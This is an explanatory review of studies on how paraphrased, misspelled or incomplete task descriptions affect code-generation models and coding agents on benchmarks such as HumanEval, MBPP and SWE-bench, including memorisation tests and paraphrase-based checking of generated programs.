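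Paleyes and colleagues conclude that models are much more robust to synonyms and paraphrases than to typos. That holds on their scale, but typos do more damage than synonyms at the same rate. If 10% of characters are wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas replacing 10% of words with synonyms changes only 10% of them. At a 60% typo rate, almost every five-letter word contains an error. The experiment shows that models handle a fully reworded description better than an unreadable one, but not how a paraphrase compares with the two or three typos that a real request might contain.

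The effect also depended on the tasks. Similarity held up best on the older LeetCode problems, which the models had probably seen in training. On the open-ended tasks, it fell below 0.5 after changes to only 10% of the description. Part of the difference arises because these tasks allow many acceptable programs. Even without any changes to the description, the similarity between reruns was only 0.7.

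None of the six studies includes a leading model of 2026, and the older results show no clear trend that would help predict how one would do. In the experiment with GPT-4o's paraphrases, DeepSeek-Coder solved more tasks than Llama 3.1 but lost about twice as large a share of them when they were reworded. InCoder, the weakest model, lost the largest share.

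## Does rewording affect coding agents that work in real repositories?

The experiments so far asked a model to write one function from the text in its prompt. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, such as one to search the project's files or run a test, and uses the result to choose the next command. It can therefore check its interpretation of a request against other evidence. InCoder-6B wrote `!=` instead of `==` for `test_distinct` and had no way to test the function. An agent could have run it on `[1, 5, 7, 9]`, got False where the example gives True, and corrected the mistake.

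But wording can also mislead an agent in a new way, because the agent must first find the relevant code and often searches for words from the request. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of real projects without changing what it did. One of their changes added unused strings containing words from the request, which misled Claude Opus 4.5's search in one case. A paraphrase could cause similar trouble by replacing a word that occurs in the code with one that doesn't.

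Most tests of agents use SWE-bench. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check that the edits resolve the issue without breaking anything else. Two later versions are also relevant here. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks that developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Pro is harder and has 731 tasks in several languages.

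Because an agent's runs are long, chance can affect them at many points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). The share of tasks solved with one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises their power analysis, detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

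### What developers ask for

To find out how people word their requests, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions from public projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs them. The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used a snapshot of 5,851 sessions and looked only at the first request in each. Of these requests, 1,589 asked the agent to write new code or to debug.

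More than half of the 1,589 texts were not users' own words. For example, 523 were plans written by the agent Claude Code. Kim and colleagues removed such texts and compared the remaining 718 real requests with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. GPT-5.4 labelled the kinds of information in each text and classified its style by formality, sentence type, certainty and use of the first person.

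| | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem, or the problem plus incidental details such as links | 88% | 7% |
| Bug reports that state the desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug reports with steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug reports that describe the software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests that give a motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

About 87% of the real requests were casual and half were imperative, whereas 94% of the benchmark problems were formal and about 89% were declarative. The real requests weren't always short, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the descriptions in four benchmarks. Pasted code and error logs may account for much of the requests' length, since the typical request contained little besides the problem.

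### The same task in several versions

Kim and colleagues then turned each benchmark problem into several descriptions that share the same underlying fix. GPT-5.4 first sorted the original text into the categories, such as problem, desired behaviour and steps to reproduce, without rewriting it. It then reworded each part in the style of the real requests: casual, confident, preferably imperative and not in the first person. Code, error messages and file paths had to stay unchanged. The researchers could make a description sparser by leaving out categories.

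This only works for problems that contain every category. There were 403 of these, including 101 for which the researchers added missing environment details from the test set-up. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked all 403 and found 22 serious errors in the sorting and none in the rewording. That left 381 families: 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. Two people checked a sample of 100 rewordings and agreed that 99 fully preserved the information and 99 the meaning. The rewordings therefore seem more reliable than the unchecked output of older tools, although the automatic check rejected only serious failures and let minor omissions through.

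For the main experiment, each task got one reworded description. Of these, 278 contained only the problem and 103 also contained incidental details, roughly the same proportions as in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted each task three times with the original description and three times with the reworded one, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model issue shell commands. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with changes in percentage points.

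| Model | Original | Realistic request | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
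| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average drop was 6.4 points, and it was much larger for bug fixes (9.1) than for feature requests (3.7). Six of the seven models also cost more per task with the realistic requests, apparently because they searched longer, but this didn't make up for the information missing from the description.

### Style alone

The realistic requests left out information as well as changing the style, so the 6.4 points don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on reworded descriptions that kept every category of information. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

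| Model | Tasks | Original | Reworded, same information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Bug fixes | 59.4 ± 1.4% | 57.8 ± 3.3% | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Bug fixes | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 56.4 ± 0.3% | +0.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Bug fixes | 54.9 ± 1.6% | 55.7 ± 0.9% | +0.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Bug fixes | 54.5 ± 1.3% | 55.0 ± 0.6% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Features | 48.3 ± 0.3% | 45.5 ± 1.8% | −2.8 |
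| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Features | 43.0 ± 2.5% | 43.7 ± 2.0% | +0.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Features | 43.2 ± 2.1% | 42.0 ± 0.3% | −1.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Features | 42.2 ± 1.6% | 38.3 ± 1.3% | −3.9 |

The average change is zero for bug fixes and −1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, a 3.9-point drop for MiMo V2.5 on feature requests, is larger than the spread between that model's runs, but the most extreme of eight results would be expected to look large even by chance.

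With three runs on fewer than 200 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of two points. For significance tests, the researchers counted a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Scored this way, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 2.1 points on feature requests, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 3.6. Its interval for bug fixes ran from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 1.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash's result for bug fixes changed from a gain of 0.2 points when averaged across runs to a loss of 1.6 when scored by majority.

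Kim and colleagues also don't report how many tasks flipped between passing and failing, so their conclusion that style has only small effects applies to the overall score, not to individual requests.

The rewording was also fairly gentle in that it preserved error messages and file paths, which an agent would search for. A user who describes an error from memory changes the style too, but gives the agent less to search for.

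### The cost of leaving something out

Kim and colleagues next removed one category at a time from the reworded bug reports. Removing the incidental details, the software environment and the steps to reproduce the bug together lowered the average score by only 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour, which left only the problem, lowered it by another 8.0 points. This second drop was significant for all four models and ranged from 7.2 to 8.8 points.

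In one of the benchmark's realistic requests, the user asks the agent to fix a "glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing" and quotes the warning. The agent could stop the error by treating the two spellings as separate terms or by merging them without a warning. A sentence describing the desired behaviour would make clear which one the user wants. Without that sentence, the request describes a different task rather than paraphrasing the original, but the hidden tests stay the same.

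For feature requests, the motivation was the most useful addition, but the evidence is weaker. Removing it lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points and the other three models' scores by between 1.8 and 2.8. The scores may have fallen less because a feature request already describes the new behaviour.

Missing information therefore explains almost all of the drop for bug fixes. For features, it is less clear how much of the drop comes from style and how much from missing information. The four models scored an average of about 4.6 points lower on the barest descriptions than on the originals, and changing only the style lowered scores by 1.8 points. Style would then account for about 40% of the loss, but the estimate of its effect is too uncertain to rely on.

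The 8 points may overstate what an ordinary user would gain from adding a sentence. At least 45% of the RealSWE tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, which supplies a list of requirements written for the benchmark. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting the text. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) warns that such additions can give away part of the solution, so some of the "desired behaviour" may have been more precise than anything a user would type. Other Pro tasks, by contrast, leave out necessary information. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited all 731 tasks and found that the main defect in 141 was that the tests required something the description never stated. Agents tend to fail such tasks however the request is worded, which would make any effect of wording look smaller.

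*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) also found a large effect of missing information but ranked the categories differently. It used GPT-5 to rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues to omit one to three kinds of information. The success rate of an agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error was most strongly associated with success, ahead of implementation details and expected behaviour, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The rankings are compatible because RealSWE treats error messages as part of the problem and never removes them.

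An agent could also ask the user for what is missing. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested this with nine frontier models on freelance jobs that required new software. Asking questions improved the results but recovered only part of the performance lost to incomplete requests.

### Changing several things at once

In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2026), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already converted benchmark issues into the kind of request that users type into a chat window, based on patterns in real developer interactions. If the new requests are realistic, the drop in the score estimates how far the benchmark overstates an agent's performance in everyday use. But the drop can't be attributed to wording, length or missing information in particular because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the conversions change several properties of a description together.

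On bug fixes in RealSWE, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 59.4% on the original issues to 48.1% on casual requests that stated only the problem. Scores on intermediate versions show that 8.5 points of this 11.3-point loss came from removing the desired behaviour, 1.6 from the change in style and 1.2 from removing three kinds of supporting detail. Without those versions, a reader might conclude that the model handles casual language badly. The breakdown could depend on the order of removal, so Kim and colleagues also tested the desired behaviour in other combinations with the two DeepSeek models. It made a difference of between 6.4 and 10.4 points each time.

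### Does back-translated text resemble a real request?

Back-translation does little to make a benchmark description resemble what developers type. Suppose an issue says, "The `runserver` command should provide an option to skip system checks." A round trip through German might produce "The `runserver` command should offer an option for skipping system checks." In RealSWE, a request for this kind of option reads "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The round trip changes a couple of words but keeps the formal, declarative sentence.

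A language model told to write casually gets closer to the target style. When two people compared 100 of the RealSWE rewordings with the originals, they judged the rewording more casual 82% of the time and more imperative 97% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rewordings would pass for real requests, since the two people only judged which of two texts was closer to the target style.

In the NLPerturbator survey, programmers rated synonyms as the most realistic change, but SWE-chat suggests that developers' requests differ from benchmark problems mainly in what they omit, which a faithful paraphrase can't reproduce. Developers also tend to supply information later. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the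 details. The agents rarely asked for clarification. A test that gives the agent one sparse request and no further help is therefore harsher than many real sessions.

SWE-chat's sample is biased because its users are early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Company developers working on private code may well write prompts differently.

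### Fixed content on other recent models

The best additional evidence comes from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the study, they reworded only the issue. A language model reordered and paraphrased the text and dropped details that didn't affect the task. A second model checked that no requirement was missing, and an engineer reviewed the result. They made three versions of each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and averaged the results.

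| Model | Solved, original | Solved, reworded | Average actions per task, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 20.5 → 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 11.3 → 11.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 46.2 → 61.5 |

The two-point drop for DeepSeek V4 Flash is not statistically significant, but the 33% increase in its actions is. An agent can apparently make up for an unfamiliar description by working longer, so a test that records only success would miss part of the effect. The other two models show no such increase.

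The wording of instructions about how to work also affected how much work agents did. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) took coding tasks and added a request to consider multiple approaches, worded in four ways. All four wordings made the models reason more, from 3.0 times the baseline with the concise wording to 6.7 times with the verbose one. The tasks themselves stayed the same, so the experiment did not test the effect of paraphrasing their descriptions.

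Neither RealSWE nor the study by Chen and colleagues includes the strongest current models. Testing those models for flips would take many more runs. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on a project's original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, and could still detect only changes of about 25 points on a single task. Claude Opus 4.5's largest average loss on rewritten code was 6.7 points over 26 tasks, and three of those tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. If rewording a request has similarly uneven effects, a few tasks could depend heavily on the wording even when the average effect is near zero.

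The tasks would also have to be harder. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the audit by Dan and colleagues, so better wording could help it solve at most four more.

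## Does stability under rewording show understanding or memorised tasks?

Coding agents solved about as many SWE-bench tasks after rewording as before. The agents may have understood what each description asked for, or they may have recognised tasks from their training data, which could include SWE-bench's public issues and fixes. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that remembers the fix needs the description only to identify the issue, which it can usually do from a paraphrase.

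### Two opposite predictions

Memorisation could make a model either more or less sensitive to wording. If the model has memorised a description word for word, together with the code that follows it, it may fail to recall the code when the description is reworded, and so score lower. If it has instead learned which solution goes with which task, it will produce the right program from any wording that identifies the task, and will look robust.

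*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorisation on the assumption that a model's performance drops sharply when memorised text is reworded. For code generation, the researchers used BART, a neural network for rewriting text, to paraphrase each description five times. They ordered the paraphrases by distance from the original and recorded the largest drop in performance from one to the next. Most of the eight open models scored below 0.4 on this test for most code-generation benchmarks, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming-competition problems. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which fits the prediction, but it also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, where StarCoder showed no such jump.

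Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous. Renaming variables affected the models less on Defects4J, a set of Java bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, than on other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of real generalisation, but concede that a model trained on many copies of an item may learn to tolerate small changes to it. Sensitivity to wording alone therefore can't show whether a model has memorised a task.

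### Old and new LeetCode tasks

Another approach is to compare tasks a model could have seen in training with tasks published later. Paleyes and colleagues did this for descriptions altered with typos or synonyms. The generated programs stayed most similar on older LeetCode tasks and varied most on the researchers' own tasks. LeetCode tasks from March 2025, posted after the models' training data ended, fell in between, and similarity on them dropped below 0.5 only once more than half of the description had changed. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the older tasks even from weak signals.

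The researchers' own tasks, which include games and simulations, are a weak test of memorisation. They are so open-ended that the programs varied even when the prompt stayed the same, and a small change in wording could lead the model to a different design whether or not it had seen the task before.

The two LeetCode sets make a better comparison because their tasks have definite answers. But a famous problem often has a standard solution that many programmers copy, and this alone would make the programs look alike. Running the code against tests avoids this, since any correct program passes.

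*LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025), from the same Cambridge group, ran the code. The researchers damaged 20 old and 20 new LeetCode tasks by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end, and gave them to five models. At a damage rate of 30%, the models lost 5% of their original score on the old tasks and 49% on the new ones. At rates above 70%, they solved none of the new tasks in 900 attempts, but 122 attempts at old tasks still succeeded. All five models solved a task whose remaining text was "Given a signed 32-bit integ", the beginning of a well-known LeetCode problem about reversing the digits of a number.

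The new tasks were also harder, with the models solving about 33% of them in their original form, compared with 61% of the old ones. Performance on harder tasks may drop sooner when information is removed, but difficulty can't explain how a model solves a task when the question is missing. Models can clearly solve a task by recognising it, even when its description is severely damaged. It is harder to tell from this experiment how much recognition helps with an ordinary paraphrase, which keeps all the information.

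### Training on the test in other words

Researchers can also train a model on benchmark tasks, so that they know what it has seen, and use different wordings for training and testing. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the HumanEval tasks, including names and coding style. Developers often try to keep benchmark tasks out of training data by searching for shared word sequences, but a filter that looked for ten consecutive words in common caught none of the rewritten versions.

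Yang and colleagues then trained CodeLlama 13B, an open model of that year, on the rewritten tasks and tested it on the originals. Its pass@1 rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, while training on the original tasks raised it to 100%. Training on the rewritten tasks therefore produced about 70% of the gain from training on the originals, which means that most of what the model had learned, though not all, didn't depend on the exact text. Training only on test tasks is an extreme case, but rewritten copies also occur in ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues found versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model had generated.

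A paraphrase test works the other way round, since the model may have trained on the original wording and is tested on a new one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, recreated this with ten open models and five benchmarks, none of which involves code. They tested each model on a benchmark and on reworded versions of it, trained the model on the original and tested it again. The table shows how often training changed a result from wrong to right or the reverse, under the milder of their two training schemes. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and RepliQA contains questions about invented documents.

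| Wording used in the test | GSM8K: results changed by training | RepliQA: results changed by training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.2% | 29.1% |
| Back-translated through Chinese | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| Synonyms | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| New sentence structure, synonyms and back-translation | 24.2% | 19.0% |

Rewording did not cancel the effect of memorisation, since the lower rows are still far from zero. Back-translation made almost no difference. Combining several kinds of rewording reduced the effect by about a third on RepliQA but hardly at all on GSM8K. The sizes may differ for programming tasks, but a light paraphrase offers little protection against memorised answers.

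### Duplicates in real training data

In these experiments, researchers deliberately added the test material to the training data. To find out how much test material training data already contains, Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's general training text and in all of its later fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted an item as a duplicate if it posed the same task, posed a broader task that includes it, or supplied the key idea for the solution.

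By this definition, every MBPP task had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the tasks from the competition site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a documented function that does this. Programmers often write such functions, so its author could have written it without seeing MBPP. Word-matching filters and other standard methods, all combined, caught only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates and 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates.

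The researchers then measured how training on duplicates affects scores. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote alternative Python solutions in addition to its five paraphrases of each MBPP description. The solutions had to pass the tests and differ from one another. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the tasks, then tested it on both halves in their original wording and on HumanEval as a control.

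| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | n/a | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The score without fine-tuning is for MBPP as a whole.)

Exact copies helped mainly with the tasks they came from, as expected if the model had memorised them. Reworded duplicates helped almost as much with the other half of the tasks as with the half they came from, and they also raised the HumanEval score. The model seems to have learned something general about short Python exercises from them, perhaps because several versions of each task gave it more varied practice. On a murder-mystery benchmark, by contrast, training on duplicates raised the benchmark score but not the score on the control.

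The MBPP figures are uncertain because each has a standard error of about 3.4 points and Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates of every task. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned models on new paraphrases, so their results don't show whether training on reworded duplicates makes a model look steadier in a paraphrase test or, if it does, whether the improvement extends to tasks without duplicates.

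### A paraphrased benchmark is not a new benchmark

Rewording an old benchmark therefore doesn't produce tasks that are new to the model. A high score on a paraphrased HumanEval may still depend on memory of HumanEval. To estimate how much familiarity contributes to robustness, a tester can apply the same method of rewording to tasks from before and after the end of the model's training data, and compare the losses:

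familiarity effect = loss on new tasks − loss on old tasks

Suppose a model solves 80% of both sets in their original wording, and rewording lowers this to 78% on the old tasks and 70% on the new ones. The familiarity effect is the 10-point drop on the new tasks minus the 2-point drop on the old ones, or 8 points, which suggests that memorisation helped the model with the reworded old tasks. A negative value would suggest that the model had relied on the exact text of the old tasks. The two sets should be equally difficult and have equally reliable paraphrases. They also need to be much larger than the LeetCode sets, because with 20 tasks a change in one result shifts the score by five points.

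A recently published task may still be familiar to a model. If someone writes a task today that asks for a function to flatten a list, the model has probably seen many solutions. Anyone writing new tasks therefore needs to search for existing equivalents. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* compared its tasks with 93 public datasets and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private.

Function names also complicate paraphrase tests, which usually leave the signature and example calls unchanged. A name such as `rolling_max` may be enough to identify a HumanEval task under any description. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models on a related task, predicting the output of programs. The models sometimes gave an outdated answer, apparently from memory, instead of the correct new one. They did this much less often, and in many cases not at all, when the names in the code were disguised. A tester could use a neutral function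 name with both wordings, although this also removes legitimate information about the task.

### Changing the task but not the wording

A paraphrase test can't show whether a model understands a familiar task or only recognises it, because the model would write the same program either way. A tester can tell the two apart by changing the task while keeping the wording nearly the same, since a model that relies on recognition would still write the program for the original task.

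| Change to a familiar description | A model that relies on recognition | A model that follows the description |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | Writes the known program | Writes a program that does the same |
| Similar wording, one requirement changed | Writes the old program | Writes a different program |
| Essential information removed | May still write the "right" program | Asks, guesses or fails |

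Sendyka and colleagues tested the middle case with a well-known problem that asks for the single median of two sorted arrays. Their version asked for the median of each array and did not mention sorting. All five models wrote code for the original problem. The failure is striking, but it comes from one hand-picked example that kept much of the original wording.

A larger test gives a more favourable picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed one piece of logic in the reference solution of each of 378 MBPP tasks and generated a matching description. Four programmers reviewed the results and judged 91% to be about as difficult as the originals. The researchers then calculated

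index = similarity of the new answers to the old solutions × relative loss in pass@1

The index is high only when both factors are high. If the similarity is 0.6 and pass@1 falls from 80% to 60%, the relative loss is 25% and the index is 0.15. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the index fell from 0.07 at 0.5 billion parameters to zero at 32 billion. This means the largest model lost no accuracy overall when the tasks changed, which is hard to explain if it was only reproducing memorised solutions. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the index stayed well above zero even for the largest model. The researchers warn that a high value doesn't prove that a model trained on the original task, since it may have misinterpreted the change.

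A contest problem can keep a familiar story but change enough to need a different algorithm. For example, running totals are a quick way to add up any stretch of a list, but they become slow if the numbers keep changing. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) included a variant only if the original solution failed on it. Pass@1 fell from 85.1% to 53.6% for five older models, and still dropped by 33.3% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the drop reflects difficulty, because some variants need more advanced algorithms than their sources. Reuse of the old algorithm in failed answers is more specific evidence of memorisation, and it became more common for GPT-4o when the researchers added the source problem to its prompt.

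Testers can also check more directly whether a coding agent has memorised a task. Chen and colleagues, who reworded the SWE-bench Verified issues, showed a model each original issue piece by piece, without giving it the code. Human experts checked whether the model mentioned specific details that it had not yet seen. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful changes with the projects' own and found them too different to have been recalled word for word. But an agent could still remember where a bug is and write its own fix.

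The most informative design would pair each task description with a paraphrase and a similarly worded description of a different task. A model would pass only if its programs behaved the same way for the original and the paraphrase, and changed correctly for the different task. A model that reproduced a memorised solution would fail, as would one that changed its program's behaviour whenever the wording changed.

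## Can paraphrases catch wrong programs or make models steadier?

Paraphrases can help a developer check a single program that has no reference solution, as well as measure a model's sensitivity to wording. Researchers have also tried to reduce the effect of wording by rewriting descriptions, editing models or training them on altered prompts.

### Checking a program by rewording the request

Wang and Zhu call their method metamorphic prompt testing. It has six steps:

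1. Have the model write a program from the original description. This is the target, the program to be checked.
2. Ask the same model for several paraphrases of the description.
3. Have it write a program for each paraphrase, with the signature and example calls unchanged.
4. Run a fuzzer on the target. This tool keeps altering inputs to reach parts of the code that have not yet run. Keep up to 20 of the inputs it finds.
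5. Run all the programs on these inputs.
6. Flag the target if more than half of the paraphrase programs give a different output from it on at least one input.

Wang and Zhu use a majority vote because a single disagreement may mean only that one paraphrase was invalid.

For example, the HumanEval task `starts_one_ends` asks how many positive integers with n digits start or end with 1. For n = 2, ten numbers start with 1 and nine end with it, but 11 does both, so the answer is 18. Suppose the target and one of three paraphrase programs count such numbers twice:

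| Input | Target | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 2 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| n = 3 | 190 | 180 | 180 | 190 |

Two of the three programs give different outputs from the target, so the method correctly flags the target. But if all four programs count the overlap twice, their outputs match on every input and the method misses the fault.

GPT-4 produced a real case of this kind on the same task. The paraphrases differed in little more than whether they said "total quantity", "total amount" or "total number", and all the programs were wrong in the same way. Wang and Zhu found that such similar paraphrases were the main reason the method missed wrong programs.

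Similar paraphrases also caused false alarms. In the task `remove_duplicates`, a program must remove every element that occurs more than once, so `[1, 2, 2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`. GPT-4 paraphrased this as eliminating "duplicate" or "repeating" integers, which many programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each, giving `[1, 2, 3]`. Programs written from such paraphrases can all make the same mistake and outvote a correct target.

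### Do paraphrases beat repeated requests?

Wang and Zhu tested the method on GPT-4's programs for the 164 HumanEval tasks, of which 24 were wrong.

| Set-up | Wrong programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Five paraphrases | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Seven paraphrases | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Five paraphrases, flag any disagreement | 83.3% | 22.1% |
| Original description submitted five times | 58.3% | 7.1% |

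With five paraphrases, the method flagged 30 programs, 18 of which were wrong. Discarding all 30 would raise the share of correct programs from 85% to 96%, but would also remove 12 correct ones. The stricter rule in the fourth row may have caught no more wrong programs than the majority vote, because its published accuracy and precision fit 18 caught programs rather than 20.

Alarms become less reliable as models improve. Suppose only 3% of a model's programs are wrong and the method's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 programs, it would catch about 22 of the 30 wrong ones but also flag 83 correct ones, so only about one alarm in five would be right. A stronger model might write more consistent programs and cause fewer false alarms, but the experiment covers only GPT-4.

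The last row of the table is the most important comparison because it gives the rerun baseline. Five paraphrases caught 18 wrong programs, while five repeats caught 14, or 13 if calculated from their published accuracy and precision. This is weak evidence that paraphrasing catches more. Even if paraphrasing caught everything that repetition did plus four more, chance would produce a split that one-sided 12.5% of the time.

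The comparison also gives both methods five extra programs but leaves out the requests needed to write the paraphrases. If writing each paraphrase takes a separate request, five paraphrases need ten requests in total, while five repeats need five. Three paraphrases need six requests, and they caught 14 wrong programs with 9 false alarms. The five repeats did almost the same, with 10 false alarms, so paraphrasing had no clear advantage when the number of requests was similar. More varied paraphrases might help, though a higher temperature might also improve repetition.

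### Repairing the description first

If unusual wording causes failures, a language model could clean up the description before it goes to the code model. Rabbi and colleagues tried this on their altered HumanEval descriptions for C++, Java and JavaScript. They told Magicoder to correct grammar, spelling and typos without deleting information or adding code. They then put the corrected description back into the prompt and had Magicoder write the program again.

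| Language | Newly passing after repair | Newly failing after repair | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% | 2.1 points |
| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% | 1.6 points |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% | 7.1 points |

These are averages over ten kinds of change, and some of the increases and decreases may be due to chance. The repair helped most with surface damage such as stray spaces. It did little for back-translated descriptions and those with synonyms, and sometimes made them worse.

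According to Rabbi and colleagues, these descriptions are already fluent, so a model asked to fix errors finds nothing to correct. If a synonym tool has turned "string" into "chain", the grammar is still correct. The repairing model also saw only the description. The researchers suggest giving it the function signature too, which might reveal that the "chain" is a string.

### Rewriting the task before coding

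Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, go further and rewrite undamaged descriptions. In their system, CodeMetaAgent (CMA), a mutator rewrites the task in four ways: with a negation, in another language, as a list of steps and as a paraphrase. A reviewer compares each version with the original using text embeddings and rejects those with a similarity below 0.8, which the mutator can revise up to three times. A generator then writes code from the accepted versions, and an evaluator runs it against the benchmark's tests.

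The table shows pass@1 on harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval Pro: original → CMA | MBPP Pro: original → CMA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 60% → 69% | 53% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 76% → 83% | 61% → 67% |
| Mistral Large | 68% → 85% | 60% → 66% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 76% | 65% → 67% |

With GPT-OSS, CMA also raised the number of resolved issues on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, from 69 to 90.

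Better wording probably doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers tested each kind of rewriting separately, paraphrasing gave GPT-4o a pass@1 of 54%, well below its score with the original text on either benchmark. Negation cut Qwen3-Coder's score on HumanEval Pro from 76% to 35%, apparently because it often changed the meaning. Such changes can pass a similarity check, since a sentence and its negation have nearly the same embedding. Rewriting the task as steps worked best, but GPT-4o still scored only 68%.

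The combination may score higher simply because it gives the model several attempts. Akhond and Uddin call it a "unified prompt-augmentation strategy", which doesn't specify how several programs become one result. If a task counts as solved when any version works, the fair baseline is several programs generated from the original description. The paper's pass@5 scores for the original text approximate that baseline, and CMA's pass@1 beats all of them. But the researchers used deterministic settings, so the five attempts were probably almost identical. For instance, GPT-OSS's score on HumanEval Pro rose only from 60% to 61% with five attempts. CMA also used about 4.4 times as many input tokens and 6.8 times as many output tokens.

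Some of the rewritings also settle ambiguities, so they are not paraphrases. One MBPP Pro task is to find the sum of the first ten octagonal numbers "for each integer in the list". Qwen3-Coder's program returned a list of sums. The step-by-step version of the task ended with an instruction to return the aggregated total, and the program generated from it returned a single number and passed the tests. The original task doesn't mention an overall total, so the mutator had added a requirement that happened to match the tests.

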